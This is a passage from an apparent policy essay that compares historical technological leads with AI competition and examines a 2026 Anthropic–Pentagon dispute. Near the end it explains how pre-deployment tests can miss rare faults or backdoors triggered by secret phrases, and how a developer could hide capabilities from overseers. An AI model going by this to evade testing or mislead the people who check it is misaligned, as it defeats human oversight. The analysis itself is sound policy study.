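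Historians have given several reasons why the United States held back. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the Pentagon, says that American moral aversion to starting a war was probably the most important. That is plausible, but the evidence can't show how strong the aversion would have been if an attack had promised a quick victory, because no president ever had that option. The aversion was also specifically to starting a war, and it hadn't kept the United States from burning dozens of Japanese cities in a war it was already fighting.

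A more practical explanation also fits the years after 1949. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that no American president who faced the prospect of nuclear war believed that dominance was achievable or safe. The Center is arguing against current American nuclear policy, so it has reason to put this strongly, but the war plans of 1949 support the claim for the period when dominance should have been easiest.

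### The Baruch Plan

American leaders also considered giving up the monopoly. Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, feared it would start an arms race, and in early 1946 he led a push for international control. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. This would have made inspection fairly simple, because any national mine would have broken the rules, whatever the country meant to do with the uranium.

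Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the idea to the United Nations in June 1946, and Baruch changed it. He wanted countries to agree on punishments for violations in advance, and he wanted the United States to keep its bombs for the time being. *Liminal 1946* reports that Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led Los Alamos, resented both changes and thought they wrecked the plan. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to use its UN veto to escape punishment.

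The Soviet Union objected to both the plan's punishments and the order of its steps. Without the veto, it could not stop a body in which most members sided with Washington from punishing it. It would also have to admit inspectors and hand over its mines while the United States still had bombs, and American scientists would still know how to build more after their government destroyed its stock. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that all countries ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, before any inspection system existed. Each plan required the other side to give up its main protection first. The UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

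Hatz reviews two explanations for the failure. One is that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The other adds growing hostility, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. The two are compatible, and the secrecy made the other problems worse. While American diplomats were proposing to share atomic technology with the world that year, Congress was passing a law under which sharing atomic secrets could carry the death penalty. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific in July, during the negotiations.

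A better plan might still have failed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, and no surviving record shows him ready to stop it for any version of the plan. The two sides also distrusted each other over issues that an agreement on uranium wouldn't have settled, including the future of Germany and Eastern Europe. Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, is more optimistic, and suggests that there might have been no Cold War if Acheson had succeeded.

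One of the works Hatz reviews contrasts the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty succeeded partly because each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The contrast is discouraging for Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal when the United States is clearly winning. The United States made the Soviet Union that kind of offer with the Baruch Plan in 1946, and Soviet leaders preferred to catch up.

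### Scientists lose control of what they built

The lead belonged to a government from the start. The army ran the laboratories, and security officers followed the scientists closely. When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. Rotblat easily showed that the agents had invented much of it, but he still had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

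Scientists had more formal influence after the war, but it helped them little when they disagreed with the government about something important. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They hoped American restraint might set an example, but Truman feared the Soviet Union would build the weapon first, and in January 1950 he announced that the United States would develop it. In 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

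Officials listened to the scientists because of their expertise, but the scientists could not block decisions, because the government owned the plants and could find other physicists willing to do the work. Frontier AI developers own their data centres and employ the people who understand the systems, so a government would find it harder to proceed without them.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

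Uncertainty about rivals is also a problem with AI, and in some ways it's worse. The Allies could look for reactors and uranium shipments, whereas a secret AI project may look like any other data centre. But China's developers publish many of their models, so Americans today know far more about their rival's progress than they knew about German or Soviet physics. They remain uncertain about unreleased models and intentions. The Allies misjudged Germany's secret work and intentions too, and found out only after spending most of the bomb project's money.

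Anyone who judges China's AI progress by its supply of advanced chips could repeat the analysts' mistake about uranium. If US officials assume that their export controls are working, they may dismiss evidence of Chinese progress as the analysts dismissed the evidence from calcium. The Soviets got uranium from low-grade ore by processing enough of it, and a developer can similarly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this takes more power and engineering. The comparison doesn't show that chip controls fail, because the Soviets did have to work harder for their uranium, and we don't know how much sooner they would have had a bomb with better ore.

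The suspicion that sank the Baruch Plan would also apply to an agreement on AI. Any agreement that lets the leader keep the best AI while everyone else stops development will look to rivals like a way to make the lead permanent. To ease that suspicion, the leader would have to give up something valuable early on. It might not be able to do so convincingly, since nobody can verify that it has deleted every copy of a model.

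Other lessons depend on how hard it was to make bombs. The United States took about three years to go from two bombs to 50, because it had to produce the plutonium and uranium for each one. An AI developer can copy a finished model in minutes and run as many copies as its chips allow. The kind of shortage that made the monopoly so hard to use would therefore not limit hacking, though it would limit drones, interceptors and anything else made in a factory.

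Atomic bombs also didn't help anyone design better bombs. The Soviet Union took four years to catch up with a fairly stable target, and having the atomic bomb gave the United States no great advantage in building the hydrogen bomb. If AI speeds up AI research, a much shorter lead could produce a wider gap in capability than the United States had in 1949. But without an intelligence explosion, the United States would have only its present lead over China of six to eight months, which is shorter than any lead in this history, including the nine months that the CIA's historians counted for the hydrogen bomb.

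Of the lessons of the atomic monopoly, American restraint may be the one that applies least to AI. The bomb could do little except kill people in large numbers, so a president who wanted to exploit the monopoly would have had to threaten a massacre and be ready to carry it out. AI could give a government many smaller ways to apply pressure, such as shutting down a port for a day or reading a rival's diplomatic messages. Public revulsion and worried allies would be much weaker obstacles to such acts, and a government might use its advantage this way without ever having to decide whether it wanted to dominate anyone. But its rival, unlike Stalin in 1946, would already have nuclear weapons, which should limit how far the government could go.

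## What other strategic technologies show

The atomic monopoly is only one case, and the bomb was an unusual weapon. Other technologies help answer questions that this case leaves open, such as what a country does when it wrongly fears that its rival is ahead, how long a lead lasts when the technology is hard to copy, and what happens when a private company holds military power.

### A lead that did not exist

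In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and by early November it had launched the first two satellites. Many Americans concluded that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. They called this supposed lead the missile gap.

The table compares American estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers with the number the Soviet Union actually had. The February 1960 estimates and the actual figures come from *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter. The later estimates come from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

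| Middle of | Estimate, February 1960 | Air Force view, February 1960 | Estimate, September 1961 | Air Force view, September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 | about 50 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | no figure | about 100 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | about 250 | 91 |

The first estimate of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have in 1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Analysts had seen the Soviet Union test its first ICBM repeatedly, so they expected it to deploy the missile in large numbers. But Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller missile, probably because the first was too cumbersome.

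Analysts did correctly conclude that the Soviet missile programme was not a crash programme, because they had expected 30 to 40 tests by the summer of 1959 and counted only 25. The Air Force, which would operate America's own ICBMs, accepted this but still predicted a much larger Soviet force, because its intelligence chief believed Moscow wanted decisive military superiority. In September 1961 the Air Force was still citing the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as evidence that it must have many missiles.

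Better information corrected most of the error. In the summer of 1961 analysts identified three missile complexes under construction, and their new estimate for mid-1963 proved accurate. In an internal draft, *History of the ‘Missile Gap’* (1968), the CIA defended its record and blamed the scare mainly on Soviet successes in space and on people who publicly compared what the Soviet Union might build with what the United States planned to build.

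In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that the American rush to build ICBMs was unnecessary and hastened the arrival of a world where a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. Given this history, they want officials to be sceptical of claims of an "AI gap" with China, partly because a country can easily fake progress in AI.

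They probably overstate what the missile gap scare caused. President Eisenhower had given the American ICBM programme top priority in 1955, two years before the Soviet test, so the United States would have built the missiles anyway, though perhaps fewer of them. Their warning about AI is sound, but a false alarm could last longer than the missile gap scare did, because AI progress is harder to observe than launch sites.

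Most American officials today think their country is ahead in AI, so the Air Force's reasoning may be the closest parallel. The Air Force assumed that its rival wanted superiority and based its estimate of the rival's forces on that assumption. An official who is sure that China wants to dominate the world through superintelligence could make the same mistake.

### A leader that made its own fleet obsolete

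In December 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with ten 12-inch guns when a typical battleship had four. It could also sustain almost 21 knots, faster than its rivals. It made every existing battleship obsolete, and Britain owned more of those than any other country. According to The National Interest's *Dreadnought*, Britain's lead fell from 25 first-class battleships to one dreadnought. Germany commissioned its first dreadnought, SMS Nassau, in October 1909, less than three years later.

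The American, Italian and Japanese navies were already planning ships similar to HMS Dreadnought when Britain built it, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. If Britain had waited, its old fleet would have become obsolete a few years later anyway, and another country would have had the first replacement. Many people at the time nevertheless blamed Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, for throwing away Britain's advantage, and some historians still do. When war broke out in 1914, Britain was still ahead, with 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17. But this lead was smaller than the one it had held in older ships, and keeping it was expensive.

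Fisher may not have wanted a battleship race. Angus Ross (2010) points out in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* that the navy's building plan for 1905 included four armoured cruisers and only one battleship. Fisher was under pressure to save money, and he thought torpedoes would soon make it too dangerous to send battleships near an enemy coast. He wanted submarines and fast cruisers with heavy guns. The rest of the navy preferred battleships and eventually got them. A leader's new technology can therefore start a race that its sponsor didn't intend.

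The United States is in something like Britain's position in 1905. It has the most powerful conventional forces in the world and one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. If superintelligence made those forces obsolete, the United States would lose more than any other country, and its security would then depend on a lead in AI of perhaps a few months. Supporters of racing can argue, as Fisher's defenders do, that someone was going to build the new weapon anyway. Other navies' plans were good evidence for that in 1905. The evidence that China is set on building superintelligence is much weaker.

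### Why stolen designs were not enough

Some leads last much longer. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, compare Germany's quick response to Dreadnought with China's long effort to match American stealth fighters. The US Air Force chose the F-22's design in 1991 and had the aircraft ready for combat in December 2005. China put its own stealth fighter, the J-20, into service in 2017, almost 12 years later. Gilli and Gilli did not think even the J-20 had closed the gap.

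*Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019), an interview, presents the view that weapons have become so complex over the past 150 years that they are now much harder to copy. A few impurities in a turbine blade, or a cooling hole of slightly the wrong width, can wreck an engine. Blueprints leave out much of what a manufacturer needs to know, because thousands of engineers and workers carry that knowledge in their heads. According to the interview, China had spent more than $20 billion on jet engines over a decade, but its most advanced ones still blew up in ground tests and its engineers couldn't work out why. China has since fitted its own engines to the J-20, so its persistence eventually succeeded.

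The political scientist Robert Farley doubted that the two cases were comparable. Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research, so one would expect Dreadnought to be easier to copy in any period. The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that Dreadnought also depended on very recent inventions, such as turbines powerful enough for a battleship, and that the F-22 built on earlier stealth aircraft. They said that on radar the older F-117 looked as big as a golf ball and the F-22 as big as a marble. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but two cases are still very little evidence for a trend over 150 years.

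Farley also noted, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), that governments sign treaties against the spread of weapons because technical difficulty alone doesn't stop it. A country that can't build a rival to the F-22 may still be able to build missiles that destroy F-22s on the ground.

Even a very large lead in air power may achieve less than expected. According to the Gillis, Israeli pilots in American F-15s and F-16s shot down 87 Syrian aircraft over Lebanon in 1982 and lost two of their own. The Syrian army still stayed in Lebanon until 2005.

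A stolen AI model, unlike a stolen blueprint, works immediately for anyone with enough chips. The Gillis' argument that know-how is hard to steal applies better to the methods for training the next model, the machines that make advanced chips, and any weapons that AI helps design. Those weapons might not stay hard to copy for long, though. The know-how behind the F-22 is hard to steal because it is spread across thousands of people. If an AI system did their work, anyone who stole the system would also get the know-how.

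### Stopping while a rival carries on

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. American officials thought the weapons were too unpredictable to be much use in war, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that biological weapons, being cheap, would help weak countries more than strong ones.

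The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it doesn't provide for inspections. Soon after signing, the Soviet government expanded its weapons programme under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed how large the programme was. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had broken the treaty.

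Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program, later said that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was ending its own program. They assumed the Americans were hiding their work better. The United States had in fact stopped, but it had no way to prove this to a suspicious rival, and it is unclear whether proof would have changed Soviet policy.

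The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale for about 20 years, which opponents of an AI treaty can cite, but it seems to have gained nothing from it. It couldn't threaten anyone with a secret arsenal without revealing it, and American nuclear weapons made a surprise attack far too dangerous. The United States could therefore safely keep its promise despite the Soviet violations.

A country that honoured an AI treaty might be vulnerable to a rival that secretly broke it. The rival could use AI to hack other governments or design better weapons without revealing that its project existed. If Aschenbrenner is right that a few months' lead could be decisive, there would also be no time to wait for a defector to expose the project.

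### A company with an army

In 1600 Queen Elizabeth I granted the East India Company, a group of London merchants, a monopoly on English trade with Asia. A 1661 charter also let the Company make war on non-Christian rulers. For a long time it used its soldiers mainly to guard its trading posts. Then in 1757, at Plassey in Bengal, Robert Clive led about 3,000 of the Company's troops against some 50,000 under the local ruler. Clive won largely because he had plotted with one of the enemy commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept his men out of the fighting.

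In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whom the East India Company had defeated, gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more territory, which brought in more taxes. By the early nineteenth century the Company had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. Its weapons gave it only a modest advantage, because Indian armies also had muskets and cannon. Disciplined infantry, regular pay, easy access to credit and the divisions among its opponents helped it more.

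The British state took control of the Company slowly. When the Company was close to bankruptcy in 1772 and asked for a loan, Parliament lent it £1.4 million. In 1773 Parliament passed the first law regulating how the Company governed, and in 1784 it set up a government board to supervise the Company's political decisions. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading in 1833. After a huge rebellion in 1857, the Crown took over the Company's territories and army, 101 years after Plassey and 85 years after the first law.

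The East India Company's history is good evidence that a company can turn an early advantage into rule over millions of people, at least if its home government lets it. Many members of Parliament owned the Company's shares, which gave them a reason to go easy on it. The same history is much weaker evidence that a company could overpower its own government. The Company conquered Indian states, but it relied on the Royal Navy and on a charter that Parliament had to renew about every 20 years, and when it ran out of money it had to accept Parliament's terms.

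### A secret lead that outsiders matched

Older methods of encryption required two people to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed a way round this, now known as public-key cryptography. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key private to unlock it.

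Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks worked out a practical method in 1973. It works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the result is extremely hard. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper heard everything they sent. GCHQ kept all of this secret, but two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published Williamson's method in 1976, and three others, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, published an equivalent of Cocks's in 1977. None of them knew of GCHQ's work, which the agency did not reveal until 1997.

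GCHQ had therefore been two years ahead on one method and four on the other, but it gained almost nothing from either lead. The methods were hard to use on the computers of the time, so the agency treated them mostly as a curiosity. The outsiders put them into use, and public-key methods now protect much of the internet.

Even when secrecy keeps a rival from copying an idea, the rival may discover it independently. This matters for AI because much of its progress comes from better training methods. If a secret project found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, researchers elsewhere might find it too within a few years. However, cryptographers needed little more than paper and an ordinary computer to rediscover and use a secret method, while someone who rediscovered a method for training frontier models would still need an enormous data centre to use it fully.

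### How far to trust these comparisons

The table sets the cases side by side.

| Case | Size of the lead | How long it lasted | What the leader gained | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | An imaginary Soviet lead; the United States was really ahead | Americans believed in it for about four years | The Soviet Union looked stronger than it was | Better American intelligence |
| HMS Dreadnought | One ship of a new kind | Less than three years, though Britain stayed ahead in numbers | Continued naval superiority, at great expense | Germany and others built the same kind of ship |
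| F-22 | The only stealth fighter of its generation | Almost 12 years, or longer if the J-20 is not as good | A probable advantage in air combat | China's J-20, at least in part |
| Biological weapons | A large Soviet programme against no American one | About 20 years | No visible benefit | Defectors, then Yeltsin's admission |
| East India Company | Better finances and discipline more than better weapons | 101 years from Plassey | Rule over much of India | The British state took over |
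| Public-key cryptography | Two methods that nobody outside GCHQ had | Two and four years | Almost nothing | Outsiders had the same ideas |

Of the six leaders, only the East India Company used its lead to rule other states, and doing so took decades. The odds of this are not necessarily one in six, because these cases are not a representative sample. People remember them because something dramatic happened, and know the details because someone eventually opened the archives. A historian writing in 1990 would have left out GCHQ's lead, and other leads may still be secret.

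Scholars of AI governance have faced similar problems with nuclear history, the comparison they use most. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. Several of the researchers she cites warn that there has been only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it to test a different policy. The same is true of the other cases here. For example, nobody knows how many missiles the United States would have built without the scare of 1957.

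Critics of the nuclear comparison also object that AI has uses throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon has only one. Battleships and stealth fighters are just as narrow, which makes them easier than AI to limit by treaty. A lead in AI is also harder to define, because a country might be ahead in hacking and behind in drones. Ding's and Horowitz's theories of diffusion account for AI's range of uses better than the nuclear comparison does, though they are less helpful for understanding a sudden crisis.

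Hatz thinks an analogy can be useful even if the two technologies are very different, because the differences can be instructive. For example, the mistaken belief in a missile gap ended when analysts could finally see the launch sites, so anyone who wants to prevent a similar mistake about AI should ask what could give analysts a similarly clear view of AI development. Used this way, history provides questions and warnings more than forecasts. Hatz also suggests that AI may be changing so quickly that the most relevant comparison shifts before researchers have finished studying the last one.

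Neither these technologies nor the atomic bomb could do much to improve themselves, which is their biggest limitation as precedents for AI. The closest precedents for self-improvement are probably machine tools, which make parts for better machine tools, and computers, which engineers use to design new chips. Both improved over decades, with people doing most of the thinking. If AI came to do nearly all of its own research, past leads would be a poor guide to how long its developer could stay ahead or how far. They would still be some guide to how people behave, such as analysts who misjudge a rival's aims or legislators who are slow to restrain a profitable company, as long as people were making those decisions.

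## Could a private developer keep its lead from its own government?

The East India Company had to accept Parliament's terms when it ran out of money. A frontier AI company is less likely to need a government loan, and it may have a model that the government badly wants. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best evidence of how such a company and its government would deal with each other. The government did Anthropic real harm but found the company's best model hard to give up. Anthropic could refuse terms it disliked, but it had no say over how the armed forces used other developers' AI.

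### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The company later supplied Claude Gov, a version for national security work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms of use for the Pentagon were looser than the public ones and allowed offensive hacking, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

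In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them, cutting 25 pages of restrictions to two prohibitions, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which retells a New York Times report. Dario Amodei defended the two prohibitions in emails to the Pentagon. He said Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

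The Pentagon held that it, not a private company, had to decide which lawful uses were safe. On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Amodei's concerns were understandable but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. No commander would want to depend on such a call in the middle of a battle. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He says a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

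Amodei's concern about surveillance was reasonable, because a promise to obey the law offers little protection where the law doesn't yet cover what the technology can do. But in a democracy, Congress would normally close that gap, rather than someone unelected like Amodei.

### The sanctions and the two lawsuits

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

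Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. Anthropic received it on 4 March, and the same day Michael emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

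The Pentagon used two laws to apply the label, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The table draws on the California order and on Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
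| Ruling | 27 August 2026: the Pentagon broke the law | 25 September 2026: the Pentagon acted lawfully, by two votes to one |
| Effect | The government can't enforce this label or the wider boycott | The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |
| Status in late November | A permanent injunction is in force | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

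In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Neither side disputed that Anthropic was unable to alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

The appeals court majority in Washington thought a supplier could pose a risk without any bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic, which trains some restrictions into Claude, might use such training to block tasks the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions",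 as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

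For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, but it can't make its contractors stop doing business with Anthropic altogether. Such a boycott would have hurt the company far more. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, less than 0.2% of the annualized revenue that Reuters reported for the company in July. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 alone under the full sanctions, and more than 100 business customers told it they were worried about being associated with it. After the California court blocked the boycott in March, the company recovered well enough to raise $81.3 billion by listing its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

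### Why the government kept using Mythos

According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times report, the Air Force wrote to many of the largest military contractors in mid-July, giving them until 1 September to remove Anthropic's products from the software they used for weapons and control systems or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month it wrote again, telling them to disregard the order for the time being.

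The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, had meanwhile kept testing Anthropic's Mythos model. The agency was looking for weaknesses in American military systems and in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be much harder to find and fix flaws in the Pentagon's systems. A former official who had left recently told the Times that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

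The Times does not say that the NSA's objections caused the Air Force's reversal. The new guidance could change again depending on the lawsuits, so the Air Force may also have been waiting for the courts. Whatever the reason, it backed down before either court issued its final ruling.

Michael never accepted that there was a contradiction. In May he called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch flaws so well. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for war activities, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the military had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

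The government gave up Anthropic's models fairly easily where a competitor's would do. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break in February, and in the summer an official said the department had put a new Google model into use four days after its release. Mythos was harder to replace because Anthropic was ahead in hacking. Anthropic's bargaining power therefore came from its lead over other American developers, and such leads have usually lasted only weeks. In September OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, so Anthropic's position may already be weaker. No public evidence shows whether the NSA has switched.

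Anthropic didn't try to keep a powerful model from its government, so the dispute doesn't show whether a company could. It briefed officials on Mythos before making it available outside the company and later gave government partners access. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude from being used for surveillance or autonomous weapons, but it may not have protected anyone from either, because the Pentagon was free to look for a more willing supplier.

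### What each side can use against the other

The US government has several powers over AI developers, and it used or threatened most of them in 2026.

| Power | What it lets the government do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Stop buying from a company and keep its products out of military work | The government loses the model, and the company may barely miss the money |
| Defense Production Act | Put its orders ahead of other customers' and demand information | It is unclear whether it can force a company to retrain a model or sell on terms it has never offered |
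| Export and security rules | Decide which foreigners may use a model and who may work on secret projects | They can also cut off allies and the company's own foreign staff |
| Seizure | Take over data centres and the models on them | The Constitution requires compensation, and the president may need Congress's approval |

According to the Times, the Trump administration briefly cut off access to Mythos for foreigners, including some of the people who invented it. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs, which was much less than Hegseth threatened.

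Seizure has the least certain legal basis. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Congress could pass a law authorising seizure for AI. Even then, a government that seized a data centre would get the current model but not necessarily the people who could build the next one. Most of them work for a few companies that pay far more than the state does.

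A developer has fewer formal powers than its government. Its most useful asset, besides a model that nobody else has, is probably speed. Seven months passed between Hegseth's announcement and the appeals court's ruling, about as long as the American lead over China. In that time Anthropic announced Mythos and released several other models. A court order or a new law may therefore apply to a system that the company has already replaced.

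Developers also know more than officials about what their models can do. The government learned about Mythos from Anthropic's briefings, and Anthropic chose when to give them. A less cooperative company could have described the model vaguely or kept it for its own use.

Political influence helped Anthropic somewhat. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in Washington, as did 149 former judges, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta later backed its request for a rehearing. None of this changed the administration's mind. The company's most effective protection was an independent court, and a company that defied the courts would lose that protection. This dependence on the courts weakens the claim that AI companies rival the state in power.

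### If officials could no longer check the model

The government currently has a good deal of control over a model once it has been delivered. According to the California order, after Anthropic hands the finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't see what officials ask the model or update it like ordinary software. To change anything, Anthropic has to train and deliver a new model. The order also says that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies first test each new model by giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing its answers with those of people and earlier models.

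These tests have two weaknesses. The first is that they can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a model does something harmful on one prompt in a million. Testers who try 10,000 prompts have about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need about 3 million for a 95% chance. If the behaviour depends on a secret phrase that the testers never use, more prompts won't help.

The other weakness gets worse as AI improves. Officers can judge a model's summary of a report by reading the report, but they have no comparable way to judge a plan for a cyber campaign that no human could have written. Comparing it with human plans would help little. A plan that also served the developer's interests might look like the best one available, and officials would then have to rely on the developer's assurance that the system was loyal to its users.

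In that situation the balance of power would shift towards the company. It could decide which abilities to reveal, and the government wouldn't know what to ask for. The Pentagon's copy of an older model would help little if the company's internal model was far ahead. Seizure would also be a weaker threat, because officials who had taken over a data centre couldn't tell whether the system was obeying them.

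The state would still have physical force, which a company lacks. The company would also lose its advantage if a second developer had an equally good model, because officials could use one company's AI to check the other's.

A government that expects to lose its ability to inspect a developer's AI has a reason to act first. The same reasoning could lead a state to launch a preventive attack on a foreign rival. Officials might seize a company that had no intention of defying them because they feared that in another year it would be too late to do so. A company that wants to avoid this should want the government to be able to check its systems, even if inspections are a nuisance.

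### Evaluators and the White House Accord

Two voluntary arrangements from September 2026 could give outsiders a better view. The first is the pledge by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside evaluators. Evaluators working inside a company can see models it hasn't released, including some it may never release. They might notice that executives had a version without the usual safeguards. Depending on how much access they get, they could also examine how a model was trained, which tests of the finished product can't show.

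But a company can withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. An evaluator can stop a release only if the company or the law gives it that power. The pledges also covered only two companies.

The second arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September, four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's right to exclude Anthropic. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court.

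A board committee with independent members could restrain a chief executive who wanted a secret version of a model, and an auditor could tell the board about it. The accord could therefore help prevent a company head from seizing power, provided the board doesn't simply do what the chief executive wants. The reported terms don't give government inspectors a right of entry or limit what a company can build. They also cover only companies' behavior, so they don't restrain a president who demands unrestricted AI for the government.

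The administration has made one demand that is closer to a real inspection. In August it told leading developers that the government would review new models to make sure they couldn't be used to make biological weapons or break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. The review exempts open models, including many Chinese ones. An executive whose company had been briefed on the policy told the Times that the exemption made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous.

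### Should the state run the project itself?

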